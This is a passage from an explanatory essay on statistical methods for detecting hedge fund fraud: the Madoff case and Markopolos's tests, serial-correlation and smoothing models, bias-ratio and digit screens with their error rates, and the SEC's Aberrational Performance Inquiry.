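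It was still very improbable. The totals include options with every strike price and expiry date, and only some would have suited Madoff. If he held a third or more of the contracts, the professional traders on the other side would have known about him. If he was out of the market that day, re-entering would have enlarged the market by 38% to 88%, and his later exit would have shrunk it again.

As the fund grew, Madoff's stated strategy would have needed more options. Markopolos put the fund at $12 billion to $20 billion in October 2001 and $30 billion in November 2005, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' hearing record, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009). At the index level of May 2000, hedging $30 billion would take about 386,000 call contracts, nearly four times as many as existed then. The market had changed by 2005, but Markopolos wrote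 to the SEC that year that there were still too few listed options, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*.

Madoff might have bought his options privately from banks, in the over-the-counter market. Markopolos doubted that this market was large enough either. A bank that sold puts on billions of dollars' worth of shares would face enormous losses in a crash, and it would normally protect itself by trading in the public markets, where others might notice. An investigator could also ask the banks whether they had made the trades.

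Madoff might instead have used S&P 500 options, which had a much larger market. Bernard and Boyle used these options in their simulation and cite Gregoriou and Lhabitant's view that S&P 100 options would have been prohibitively expensive. But Fairfield Sentry told its investors that the options were on the S&P 100.

According to Markopolos's own timeline of the case, which Reg Compliance Watch reproduces, a marketing executive at the Chicago exchange told him in September 2006 that several S&P 100 option traders also believed Madoff was a fraudster. The account is second-hand, but these traders were among the people best placed to notice positions of that size.

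Of these tests, only the capacity test can rule out the strategy as Madoff described it, including his market timing, because even perfect foresight can't supply option contracts that don't exist. It rules the strategy out only when the positions he claimed exceed the whole listed market, and it applies only to listed options. For May 2000, it made the strategy improbable. The simulation and the theory rule out a collar on ordinary shares that stays in the market all the time. If the manager could time the market in secret, they show only how extraordinary his timing would have to be.

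### What Markopolos could show before the confession

Bernard and Boyle, Forray, and Riskdata all published their analyses after Madoff's arrest, when they already knew his returns were fraudulent. An analyst who knows this can look for tests that Madoff fails and overlook honest managers who would fail them too.

Markopolos's submission largely answers this objection. Its return series ends in March 2000 and its option data are from that May, more than eight years before the confession. It includes the capacity calculation and the argument that a portfolio of shares should move with the market. It also compares a Madoff feeder fund with Gateway, a mutual fund that used shares and options similarly. From 1993 to 1999, Gateway earned 10.27% a year, the Madoff feeder 15.62% and the S&P 500 19.58%. The feeder had three losing months out of 87, compared with 26 for the index.

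The date of Markopolos's first warning to the SEC is slightly uncertain. He gives it as May 1999 in the opening of his 2005 submission, which Knab (2008) reproduces in *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)*. However, he testified that it was May 2000, and the option data support the later date.

One of Markopolos's errors in 2000 made the record look less odd than it was. He gave the feeder fund's annual volatility as 4.32%, a third of the index's, but the monthly figure in his spreadsheet, 0.83%, is equivalent to 2.9% a year. In 2009 he told Congress that the fund had less than 22% of the index's risk.

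Markopolos sounded more certain in hindsight. In 2009 he testified that he had proved mathematically in less than four hours that Madoff was a fraud. His early submission was more careful. It set out three possibilities: that Madoff was extremely talented or lucky, that the returns were real but came from some other process, and that the fund was a Ponzi scheme. He wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions that things are not what they seem".

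Markopolos took the second possibility seriously. Madoff's brokerage handled many customer orders, and a dishonest broker who sees an order coming can buy the shares first and profit when the order pushes up the price, an illegal practice called front-running. Markopolos treated advance knowledge of orders as a very short-lived option and priced it with the Black-Scholes formula. For a typical $46 share, he valued one minute's knowledge at 3 cents and fifteen minutes' at 12 cents.

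A fund can earn these small sums repeatedly. To make 15.6% a year at 12 cents a share, it would have to turn over all its capital about 60 times a year, or about 240 times at 3 cents. Markopolos testified that front-running had seemed a likely explanation for a fund of the size he assumed in 2000 and 2001, and that he could not then distinguish it from a Ponzi scheme. At $30 billion, 60 turnovers would mean buying $1.8 trillion of shares a year. As his estimates of the fund's size rose, Markopolos decided that the brokerage's customers would have noticed that much trading.

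Markopolos never entirely ruled out front-running. After meeting him on 25 October 2005, an SEC official in Boston recorded both the Ponzi scheme and front-running explanations in an email in the chain *Madoff Investment Securities* (Lamore, 2005). In his own email of 7 November, in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, 2005), Markopolos called the business "likely a Ponzi Scheme" but allowed a slight chance that the returns were real and came from front-running. His tests compared the record with Madoff's stated strategy, and the record would have failed them under either explanation. Telling the two frauds apart required finding out whether Madoff had made any trades at all.

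## Return smoothing and the tests for serial correlation

Analysts can also test a record without knowing the manager's strategy, using only the order of the returns. They measure *serial correlation*, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. At a lag of one month, it is positive if good months tend to follow good months, and negative if good and bad months tend to alternate.

### Why a liquid fund's returns should be nearly uncorrelated

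An asset is liquid if people trade it often enough that it always has a recent market price. The monthly returns of a fund that holds liquid assets should have almost no serial correlation. If one good month tended to follow another, traders would buy after each good month to profit from the next, and their buying would move the next month's gain into the current price until the pattern disappeared.

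Many hedge funds report returns with substantial serial correlation. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov concluded in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns* (2004) that the most likely cause is illiquid assets. If a bond trades in March and not again until May, its price in April still reflects what investors knew in March. If bad news arrives in April, the fund reports the loss a month late.

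Some managers and brokers fill the gap between trades by extending a straight line from the last price, which makes the returns even smoother. Getmansky and colleagues note that even a conscientious manager can end up with smoothed returns. Averaging quotes from three brokers lowers the measured volatility, and it also creates serial correlation if the quotes are out of date.

A manager can also smooth his returns deliberately, for example by holding back part of a good month's gain to offset a later loss. This is much easier with illiquid assets than with listed shares, whose stated value anyone can check against the published price. Madoff claimed to hold Treasury bills, index options and shares in very large companies, which would have left him little room for either kind of smoothing.

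### The weighted-average model

Getmansky and colleagues treat each reported return as a weighted average of the fund's true returns in the current month and the *k* months before it:

reported return in month *t* = θ₀*R*(*t*) + θ₁*R*(*t* − 1) + … + θₖ*R*(*t* − *k*).

Here *R* is the true return, and the weights θ lie between 0 and 1. They sum to 1, so every gain or loss eventually appears in full. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a true loss of 10% shows up as losses of 5%, 3% and 2% in three successive months, if the fund has no other gains or losses.

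Suppose that the true returns are independent, with mean μ and volatility σ. The reported returns also have mean μ, because the weights sum to 1. Their variance, which is the square of volatility, is smaller. The variances of independent quantities add up, after one multiplies each by the square of its weight, so the reported variance is

σ² × (θ₀² + θ₁² + … + θₖ²).

In the example, the squared weights sum to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the reported volatility is √0.38, or 62%, of the true volatility. Since the average return has not changed, the Sharpe ratio rises by a factor of 1/√0.38, or 1.62.

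Serial correlation arises because neighbouring reports contain some of the same true returns. The correlation at a lag of *m* months is the sum of the products of weights *m* places apart, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

- lag 1: (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.38 = 0.55
- lag 2: (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.38 = 0.26

At three months or more the reports have no true returns in common, and the correlation is zero.

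Smoothing also hides a fund's dependence on the market. In the example, the fund's beta against the current month's market return falls to half its true value, and the rest appears as a response to the market's returns in the previous two months. A fund that averages its returns equally over three months overstates its Sharpe ratio by 73%, and one that averages them over six months overstates it by 145%.

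An analyst can undo the effect on volatility without knowing the weights. Because they sum to 1,

true variance / reported variance = 1 + 2 × (sum of the serial correlations).

In the example this is 1 + 2 × (0.553 + 0.263) = 2.63, which is 1/0.38.

In the model, a fund reports part of its returns late, but this hardly changes their total. Over any long period, the reported and true totals differ only by the returns earned before the start but reported during the period, and those earned during the period but not yet reported by the end. With the example's weights, the typical difference is about three quarters of one month's true volatility, whether the period is two years or twenty.

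### Estimates for hedge funds

An analyst can estimate the weights from the fund's returns alone by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the reported series most probable. This method can't distinguish weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the same weights in reverse order, because both produce the same serial correlations. The analyst therefore has to rule out the reversed order by assumption.

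Another method is to regress the reported returns on the current and previous months' returns of a market index. If the coefficients are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, they sum to a true beta of 0.60, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This works only if the fund follows the chosen index.

Getmansky and colleagues applied their model to data on 908 hedge funds from November 1977 to January 2001 and found that smoothing varied considerably by investment style. *Is your hedge fund manager too smooth?* (Lux, 2002) reported figures from an early version of the study, which treated each reported return as a weighted average over three months. The weight on the current month was close to 1 for funds that traded liquid instruments such as futures, and averaged about 0.7 for illiquid strategies such as fixed-income arbitrage (betting on price differences between related bonds).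 The lowest weight Lux mentions for a single fund is 0.464.

If the three weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the fund's Sharpe ratio is 36% too high.

Bollen and Krepely (2006), in *A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry*, found a similar ordering in another database. The average serial correlation at one month was 0.05 for global macro funds, which mostly trade in large, liquid markets, and 0.06 for funds that only buy and hold securities. It was 0.19 for emerging-market funds and 0.20 for funds that buy the debt of troubled companies. One would expect this pattern if illiquid assets cause most of the correlation, but it does not rule out deliberate smoothing, because illiquid assets also give managers the most freedom to choose valuations.

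### The Ljung-Box test

Even independent returns will show some serial correlation by chance. With *n* months of data, each estimate has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, or 0.13 for five years. The Ljung-Box test combines the estimates at several lags into one statistic:

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × [ρ₁²/(*n* − 1) + ρ₂²/(*n* − 2) + … + ρₘ²/(*n* − *m*)],

where ρ₁ is the estimated correlation at one month, ρ₂ at two months, and so on up to *m*. If the returns are independent, *Q* approximately follows the chi-square distribution with *m* degrees of freedom and averages about *m*.

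For a fund with the example's correlations of 0.55 and 0.26 and five years of returns, *Q* is about 24. If the returns were independent, *Q* would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the test would detect the smoothing easily. Milder smoothing is harder to detect. Bollen and Krepely cite an average one-month correlation of 0.12 for the funds in the Getmansky study. With five years of data and one lag, that gives a *Q* of 0.9, far below the 5% threshold of 3.84. An analyst would need about 22 years of returns to reach that threshold.

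Because the formula squares each correlation, *Q* also does not show whether the correlation is positive, as smoothing implies, or negative.

### Losses reported late

Neither the weights nor the Ljung-Box test can distinguish stale prices from deliberate smoothing. Getmansky and colleagues wrote, in a passage Lux quotes, that "no statistical procedure can identify malice or intent". Bollen and Krepely tried to distinguish them by considering the manager's motives. A manager who delays reporting a gain looks worse than competitors, while one who reports a large loss at once may lose clients. A dishonest manager would therefore tend to report gains promptly and delay reporting losses.

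Bollen and Krepely's main illustration is the currency options desk at National Australia Bank, where traders entered false transactions to conceal losses that reached 360 million Australian dollars by January 2004. Investigators reconstructed the desk's results for 15 months. In five of those months, the desk had reported a profit when it had made a loss. It understated its profits only when offsetting earlier overstatements. Bollen and Krepely also looked at 34 SEC hedge fund cases involving misrepresented returns, and none of the agency's announcements mentioned a fund undervaluing its assets.

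Their test, which appeared in a journal in 2008 under the names Bollen and Pool, measures *conditional serial correlation*, meaning serial correlation that differs after good and bad months. Outsiders cannot see a fund's true returns, so the analyst first estimates how the fund moves with market factors or hedge fund indices. A month counts as bad if the return predicted from these is below average. The analyst then fits

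*R*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁ × *R*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂ × *D*(*t* − 1) × *R*(*t* − 1),

where *R* is now the reported return and *D* is 1 for a bad month and 0 for a good one. The coefficient *b*₁ measures how far a good month carries over into the next, and *b*₂ measures how much more a bad month does. The test flags a fund if *b*₂ is positive and too large to put down to chance.

To find out how often the test works, Bollen and Krepely simulated managers who reported good months' returns in full but spread each bad month's return equally over two months.

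| Length of record | Conditional smoothers the test flagged |
|---|---|
| 120 months | about 80% |
| 60 months | about 50% |
| 36 months | about 33% |

In these simulations, the analyst knew which months were bad. When the simulated funds had histories of realistic length and the analyst had to infer the bad months, the test caught about a third. It flagged only about 2% of simulated funds that smoothed gains and losses alike.

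The test flagged 178 of 3,689 real funds, or 4.8%, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected by chance alone. It flagged 0.9% of 5,458 equity mutual funds, whose managers have much less discretion over valuations.

Bollen and Krepely then tested funds that the SEC had accused of fraud. Eighteen had enough data, and the test flagged five of them, or 28%. That is about six times the rate among funds in general, so a flag is evidence of fraud. With only 18 cases, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to just over 50%. The SEC's cases also included offences such as theft and illegal short selling, so some of the 13 funds that passed may have reported their returns correctly.

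### Could illiquid assets explain the pattern?

The conditional test answers the simplest version of the illiquidity objection. If prices are equally stale in good and bad months, gains and losses appear in reported returns equally late, and *b*₂ should be close to zero.

But trading often dries up when markets fall. An honest manager may then have current prices in good months but only old prices or models in bad ones, so he reports gains on time and losses late. The 2% false-alarm rate does not apply to this case, because Bollen and Krepely's simulations assumed that honest smoothing was the same in all months.

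They acknowledged the problem and ran the test on hedge fund indices, which average the returns of many funds. Eight of the ten indices had significant serial correlation, but none had significantly more of it after bad months. If falling markets regularly delayed reporting across a whole style of fund, the index for that style should have shown it. They also applied the test to mutual funds and market factors, but those results are weaker evidence because both consist mostly of liquid assets, which would never have had the problem.

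An earlier study by Asness and colleagues, which Bollen and Krepely discuss, found that a broad hedge fund index responded to the previous period's share market return with a coefficient of 0.79 when the market had fallen and only 0.17 when it had risen. Late reporting of losses, honest or not, would explain this asymmetry. Bollen and Krepely suggest that it might instead come from the option-like strategies of many hedge funds.

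The characteristics of the flagged funds are also ambiguous. Funds with unpredictable flows of investors' money were more likely to be flagged, which fits the idea that managers hide losses to prevent withdrawals. Funds that made investors wait longer to withdraw were also more likely to be flagged. Bollen and Krepely suggest that a manager with nervous clients may both restrict withdrawals and manipulate returns, but a fund with illiquid assets also needs long waiting periods, because it cannot sell quickly. The predicted probability of a flag was 6.4% for unaudited funds and 3.2% for audited ones, although this difference was significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

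The conditional test therefore narrows the range of honest explanations but doesn't eliminate them. An investigator following up a flag would need to see how the fund valued particular assets in its bad months, and whether the manager ignored prices he could have used.

### Private equity and private credit

Smoothing matters most for assets that rarely trade. Private equity funds own companies without listed shares, and private credit funds hold loans that lenders usually keep until they are repaid. Such funds commonly estimate the value of their holdings once a quarter. Getmansky and colleagues say that the model needs a longer averaging period for a private equity fund than for a fund that holds listed shares.

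Suppose a private fund has a true volatility of 20% a year, and each quarter it reports the average of its true returns over the last four quarters. The fund will report a volatility of 10% and twice its true Sharpe ratio. Its beta against the current quarter's market return will be a quarter of the true figure. An investor comparing it with listed shares of the same true risk would think it half as risky, even if every valuation was made in good faith.

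The first serial correlation would be 0.75, which is easy to detect. It is much harder to tell whether the manager delays only his losses. Ten years of quarterly reports provide 40 observations, and in Bollen and Krepely's simulations, the conditional test detected only a third of the smoothers from 36 observations.

Stale values can also move money between investors. If a fund has lost value but not yet reported the loss, an investor who withdraws is paid too much, at the expense of those who stay. Getmansky and colleagues observe that a fund can prevent this by letting investors enter and leave only on dates when an independent party values the assets, though the published returns would still be too smooth.

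### Fairfield Sentry's serial correlations

*Be Wary of Serial Correlation* (2008), published in the month of Madoff's arrest, used his consistent returns to illustrate Lo's work on smoothing. It claimed that a fund with exactly the same return every month is perfectly serially correlated, which confuses serial correlation with low volatility. A constant series has no variation, so its serial correlation is undefined. Returns that vary randomly between 0.8% and 0.9% are extremely steady, but their serial correlation is about zero.

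Readers can test Fairfield Sentry's record for serial correlation using the monthly table in Fairfield's August 2007 fact sheet. The table covers 201 months, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07.

| Lag | Smoothing with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Fairfield Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| 2 months | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 3 months | 0 | 0.07 |

The one-month correlation is negative, whereas smoothing would make it positive. Fairfield Sentry's returns tended to alternate between higher and lower months. From January to May 1999, the fund reported 1.99%, 0.11%, 2.22%, 0.29% and 1.45%. In the same months of 2000, it reported 2.14%, 0.13%, 1.77%, 0.27% and 1.30%. The two sequences are curiously similar, but a search through almost 17 years of returns is likely to turn up some coincidences.

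The Ljung-Box statistic, *Q*, is about 18.7 for the three lags. Independent returns would produce a value that high about three times in 10,000, so the fund clearly fails the test. An analyst who looked only at *Q* might conclude that Madoff had smoothed his returns. But the weighted-average model cannot produce a negative correlation from independent true returns, because its weights and their products are all zero or positive.

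Performance fees can make serial correlation negative, but the largest effect in Getmansky and colleagues' simulations was only −0.044. A negative correlation also doesn't show by itself that returns were invented. CME Group's *It's the autocorrelation, stupid* reports that managed futures funds, which trade in liquid futures markets, also tend to have negative serial correlation in their returns.

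Correcting Fairfield Sentry's volatility for smoothing raises it only from 2.45% to about 2.5%, because the three correlations sum to 0.02 and the formula therefore gives a true variance 1.04 times the reported one. Madoff would have had to average his returns equally over about 19 months to reduce the 10.72% volatility of the simulated collar in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* to 2.45%, and the one-month correlation would then have been about 0.95.

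There is no sign that he delayed his losses either. Only one of the 14 losing months, January 2003, came just before another loss. On average, the fund gained 0.99% in the month after a loss, compared with 0.87% over all months. This is only a rough version of the conditional test, because it identifies bad months from the fund's own returns instead of the market's.

Tests for smoothing assume that a fund has true returns and has spread them over time. Madoff had none to spread, so he could choose each month's figure without regard to the last. The total he reported could also keep exceeding the true total by more and more, whereas smoothed returns eventually add up to it. A fraudster who drew his monthly returns at random from a bell curve, with Fairfield Sentry's average and volatility, would usually pass both the Ljung-Box test and the conditional test. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats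 for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) describes other screens, which examine the distribution of returns for signs of invention, such as too few losses or too many repeated values.

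## Screens for falsified returns and their error rates

Analysts can also ignore the order of the returns and count how often each value appears. People who adjust or invent figures tend to avoid reporting small losses, repeat values and favour certain digits.

### The gap just below zero

A monthly return of +0.1% should be only slightly more common than one of −0.1%, so a chart of how often each return occurs across many funds should show no sudden jump at zero. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, found that hedge funds reported far more small gains than small losses. Their data covered more than 215,000 returns from 1994 to 2005, according to Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008).

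The method fits a smooth curve to the whole distribution and compares it with the actual number of returns in a narrow band beside zero. Suppose the curve predicts that 2,000 of 100,000 returns will fall in the band just below zero. Chance would typically move that number by about 44, so a count of 1,700 would be very hard to explain by luck. A single fund with 60 monthly returns should have 1.2 in the same band, and about 30% of the time it would have none by chance. Jylhä (2011), in *Hedge Fund Return Misreporting*, puts the minimum for this method at tens of thousands of returns. The gap is therefore evidence about the industry and cannot identify a dishonest fund.

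Bollen and Pool found the gap in live and defunct funds of all ages, so a quirk of the databases is an unlikely cause. The gap disappeared in the three months ending with an audit, although managers who were good at avoiding losses should have avoided them in those months too. It also disappeared when returns were measured over two months at a time. A manager who reports +0.1% instead of −0.1% in March and subtracts the difference from April's return still reports the correct two-month total.

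The main objection, made by Philippe Jorion and Christopher Schwarz in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting? Or Not?* (2014), is that incentive fees can create the gap without any misreporting. A fund usually charges such a fee only on gains above its *high-water mark*, the highest value on which it has already charged one. If a fund is exactly at its mark and charges 20%, a gain of 0.125% before fees becomes 0.1% after them, while a loss of 0.1% stays the same. The band from zero to 0.1% therefore contains all gains of up to 0.125%, while the matching band below zero contains only losses of up to 0.1%. If small gains and losses were equally common before fees, the upper band would hold 25% more returns.

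The effect should be smaller across the industry, because some funds would show no jump at zero. A fund far below its high-water mark pays no fee on a small gain. A fund that has already accrued a fee during the year reverses part of it after a loss, so the fee shrinks its losses as well as its gains.

Bollen and Pool's result for audits is a weaker reply to this objection than it seems, because audits usually cover the calendar year and few funds are still exactly at their marks in its last months, so the effect of fees should fade then too. Jylhä found the most misreporting in young funds and in months when investors were adding money, but those funds are also more likely to be at or near their marks. A better reply is that, as Jylhä notes, the gap is larger among funds whose assets are easier to misvalue, such as the debt of troubled companies. Fees probably explain part of the gap, but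 they do not easily explain why it depends on the assets, since the fee calculation is the same whatever a fund owns.

### Flags for a single fund

Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, proposed a set of flags for judging funds one at a time. Bilney's (2013) summary of the paper, which has the same title, lists tests for too few losses, too many zeros, too few distinct values, recurring pairs of returns and an unusual distribution of final digits. Bollen and Pool also used tests of serial correlation. Each flag has a threshold. For example, a fund triggers the flag for too few losses if the probability of so few is below 10%.

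Fairfield Sentry would have narrowly triggered that flag. If its returns had been normally distributed, the chance of 16 or fewer losing months in 215 would have been somewhat under 10%.

The final digit of a return reported to two decimal places should be almost random, so each digit should appear about a tenth of the time. In Bernard and Boyle's table of Fairfield Sentry's returns, 38 of the 215 end in 6, when one would expect 21 or 22. The chi-square statistic for all ten digits is about 17, almost exactly the 5% threshold of 16.9. This is weak evidence, because about one honest fund in twenty would score at least as high. Fairfield Sentry also deducted its fees from the returns, which would have changed the final digits of the returns Madoff reported.

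Problem funds triggered the flag for repeated values more often than any other, according to Bilney. But an honest fund with steady returns will also have repeated values, because its returns fall within a narrower range. With a monthly volatility of 0.7%, 60 returns rounded to two decimal places should include about seven matching pairs. With a volatility of 4%, they should include about one. The threshold for this flag therefore has to depend on the fund's volatility.

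Another flag marks returns with no reliable relation to any of a set of market factors that researchers build to mimic common hedge fund strategies. Fabricated returns may lack such a relation, but so may the returns of a manager with an original strategy, as Vanderbilt University acknowledges in its account of the flags.

This flag might have missed Madoff. Fairfield Sentry's correlation of 0.32 with the S&P 100 was far too low for the strategy he described, but it was still statistically significant, since any correlation above about 0.14 is significant over about 200 months. A fund with the same correlation and only three years of returns would not reach significance, and so could be flagged. An analyst who knows a fund's strategy can check whether its returns track the right benchmark closely enough, while a general screen only tests whether they are related to any benchmark.

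Using many flags also produces more false alarms. If an honest fund has a 10% chance of triggering each of ten independent flags, it has a 65% chance of triggering at least one. Bollen and Pool therefore also combined their flags into a single score.

### The bias ratio

Adil Abdulali, a risk manager at the investment firm Protégé Partners, devised the *bias ratio* to measure the shortage of small losses in a single fund. If σ is the standard deviation of the fund's returns,

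bias ratio = (number of returns from 0 to σ, inclusive) / (1 + number of returns from −σ up to, but not including, 0).

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. *Bias ratio*, a published piece of code, centres the count on the fund's average return instead of zero, so it measures how lopsided the returns are and no longer directly shows whether the manager avoids losses.

Suppose that a fund reports these returns over a year, in per cent:

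0.4, 0.8, −0.2, 0.3, 1.1, 0.1, −1.6, 0.6, 0.2, 2.0, −0.5, 0.7.

Their standard deviation is 0.88. Seven returns lie between 0 and 0.88, and two lie between −0.88 and 0. The ratio excludes the other three because they fall outside these ranges. The ratio is 7 / (1 + 2), or 2.3.

Now suppose the manager reports the third month as +0.1% and adds the 0.3-point difference to the large loss in the seventh, which becomes −1.9%. The average return stays the same and the standard deviation rises slightly, to 0.93. There are now eight small gains and one small loss, so the ratio rises to 8/2, or 4. Moving one small loss has nearly doubled the ratio, which also shows how unstable it is over a short record.

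*The Madoff Case* puts Fairfield Sentry's bias ratio at between 6 and 7 from August 2005, compared with 1 to 3 for most funds in the same category. *The Bias Ratio As A Hedge Fund Fraud Indicator* (van Dyk, van Vuuren and Heymans, 2014) calculated the ratio over successive 36-month periods and found values from 3 to 8, where 8 was the maximum allowed. For the full 215 months, Bernard and Boyle's table shows 88 returns between zero and one standard deviation (0.71%) and 16 losses, all smaller than one standard deviation. The ratio is therefore 88/(16 + 1), or 5.2.

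An honest fund with normally distributed returns and the same average return and volatility as Fairfield Sentry would have a bias ratio of about 3. Much of Fairfield Sentry's high bias ratio therefore reflects its high Sharpe ratio. A fund that held only Treasury bills and never lost money could have a far higher bias ratio than Madoff's.

*The Madoff Case* claims that the bias ratio is more selective than the Sharpe ratio. The bias ratio flagged 20 of 2,281 funds as suspicious, while the Sharpe ratio flagged 78 of 1,952, and both groups included the same six identified frauds. But those six were Madoff's fund and its feeders, so they were all part of one fraud. Abdulali wrote the paper with two executives of Riskdata, whose software calculates the bias ratio.

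The paper also gives ratios of 6 for Bayou, a hedge fund that admitted inventing its returns, and 7 for Beacon Hill's Safe Harbor fund, another fraud. These examples show that the ratio can be high in a fraudulent fund, but not how often it is or how many honest funds would score as high.

Because Fairfield Sentry's returns had low serial correlations, van Dyk and colleagues ruled out illiquid assets and concluded that only smoothing could explain its high ratio. But low serial correlations are also evidence against smoothing, and the researchers overlooked the possibility that the returns were invented. They then looked for similar warning signs among 184 funds that traded in liquid markets and found them in 15. That is 8% of the sample, which would be a very high rate of fraud, so most of the 15 were probably honest.

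### What one flag is worth

Bollen and Pool had a better basis for measuring errors because they compared 195 "problem" funds, which had faced SEC enforcement actions or investors' lawsuits, with 8,575 other funds from 1994 to 2008. They also separated reporting violations, such as overvaluing assets, from offences such as insider trading, which do not necessarily distort reported returns.

*Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2019) reports that 51% of the funds accused of reporting violations had returns unrelated to any factor, compared with 23% of funds without recorded problems. The likelihood ratio is 51/23, or about 2.2.

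Suppose that 2% of all funds falsify their returns. The true share is unknown. Problem funds made up 2.2% of the sample, but some had committed other offences, and the others in the sample may include undetected frauds. Among 10,000 funds, the flag would give these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies returns | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| Honest | 2,254 | 7,546 | 9,800 |
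| Total | 2,356 | 7,644 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,356 flagged funds, 102 (4.3%) falsify their returns. A flag roughly doubles the probability of falsification from the initial 2%, but about 22 of every 23 flagged funds are honest. Passing the screen lowers the probability only to 1.3%.

The flag is still useful to an agency that cannot examine every fund. The agency would have to examine an average of 50 funds chosen at random to find one that falsified its returns, but only 23 if it chose among flagged funds. Bollen compares such screening with how the US tax authority chooses which tax returns to audit.

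If a second flag has the same error rates and is independent of the first among both honest funds and falsifiers, 26% of falsifiers (52 funds) and 5.3% of honest funds (about 518) trigger both. The probability that a flagged fund is a falsifier then rises to 9.1%. Raising it above 50% would take five such flags, and only 7 of the 200 falsifiers would trigger all five.

Flags are rarely independent, because one cause can trigger several. An honest fund full of rarely traded bonds can report many zeros and repeated values, and its returns may have little relation to the current month's market. If half of the honest funds that trigger one flag also trigger the second, instead of 23%, and 70% of the flagged falsifiers do, the probability that a fund with both flags is falsifying its returns is only 6.0%. If the same funds always trigger both flags, the second adds no information.

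Bollen and Pool's combined score did better than any single flag in this example. According to Bilney, almost half of the funds with reporting violations scored higher than 90% of the non-problem funds. If an agency examined every fund above that level, it would catch about 50% of falsifiers but also examine 10% of honest funds. Assuming 2% of all funds falsify their returns, about 9.3% of the funds it examined would be falsifiers. That is about the same share as with two independent flags, but the agency would catch nearly twice as many falsifiers.

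A warning can come years before exposure. In 2009 an industry newsletter called the returns of AIJ Investment Advisors, a Japanese company, "unnaturally stable", and in 2012 the company came under suspicion after claiming a return of 241% since 2002. In Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012), Bollen described such warnings as "a reliable predictor of the risk of fraud". His own figures support a more modest claim, because most funds that trigger a warning would be honest unless fraud were far more common than 2%.

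### Undetected fraud and managers who adapt

Bollen pointed out that some of the 8,575 comparison funds may have been fraudulent, which would make the flags look less accurate than they are. If 10% of the comparison funds had falsified returns without being caught, and 51% of those triggered the factor flag, the true false-alarm rate would be about 20% instead of 23%, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.2 to about 2.6.

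That calculation assumes that undetected frauds resemble the known ones. But investors and the SEC may have caught some managers partly because their returns looked odd. Managers who reported more plausible returns would be more likely to escape detection, and the flags would catch less than 51% of them. A sample of known cases cannot measure this bias.

Managers can also learn what the screens look for. Bilney notes that a published pattern in finance often loses its value quickly, but he expects these flags to remain useful because they reflect managers' incentives. That is more true of some flags than others. A manager who invents his returns can use a random number generator to avoid repeated values and unusual final digits without making the returns less attractive. But to pass the test for too few losses he has to report more of them, and to pass the factor test he has to let his results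 move with some market, so he loses part of the steadiness that attracts investors.

A patient fraudster might report the return of a share index each month, plus a tenth of a percentage point and some random variation. This record would look like a competent manager's and would probably pass every screen described here.

### Predicting fraud from disclosures

In *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (2012), Stephen Dimmock and William Gerken predicted fraud not from returns but from the disclosures that investment advisers must file with the SEC, including past legal and regulatory violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring arrangements. They found that an investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the frauds.

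If 2% of firms were fraudulent, about 12% of the firms in that riskiest group would be. This is close to the 9.3% for Bollen and Pool's combined score, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the studies define fraud differently and flag different shares. The 12% applies to the riskiest 5% of firms, while the 9.3% applies to funds above a cut-off that 10% of non-problem funds exceed.

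Adding disclosures to a returns-based screen probably improves it more than adding another test of the same returns, because a stale bond price can trigger several statistical flags at once but does not affect whether the manager has a conflict of interest. However, this method requires filings, and Madoff did not register as an adviser until 2006, so for most of the fraud he had filed no adviser disclosures to analyse.

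### The SEC's Aberrational Performance Inquiry

After Madoff's arrest, the SEC began to screen hedge funds itself. Under its Aberrational Performance Inquiry, a unit of the Enforcement Division compared funds' returns with their stated strategies and other benchmarks, then looked more closely at funds whose results did not fit (SEC, 2011). Robert Khuzami, the division's director, said the approach could find fraud earlier and without a tip or complaint.

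The SEC did not publish its formulas. Vedder Price's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Shift to More Proactive Approach* recounts Khuzami's remark that the unit was focusing on funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%. That rule would have missed Fairfield Sentry because its average return was too ordinary. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Hedge Fund Managers with Unexplained Aberrational Performance* describes a wider search for returns that were too high, too low or inconsistent with the fund's strategy. Madoff's returns were clearly inconsistent with his strategy.

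The SEC announced four cases from the inquiry in December 2011. The table below also includes Yorkville, which followed in October 2012 and was the inquiry's seventh case by the SEC's count (SEC 2012).

| Fund or adviser | Main allegation |
|---|---|
| Millennium Global Emerging Credit Fund | The portfolio manager supplied false prices for two illiquid holdings, which overvalued them by as much as $163 million |
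| ThinkStrategy | The firm overstated its returns and made them look consistently positive and steady |
| Solaris | The manager secretly put more than $3.6 million of the fund's money into a company he chaired |
| LeadDog | The owners hid conflicts of interest and one owner's regulatory history |
| Yorkville | The firm overvalued its investments to hide losses and collect higher fees |

ThinkStrategy and its director had consented to court judgments by the time of the SEC's announcement. The other entries describe the SEC's allegations in cases that were still open when it announced them.

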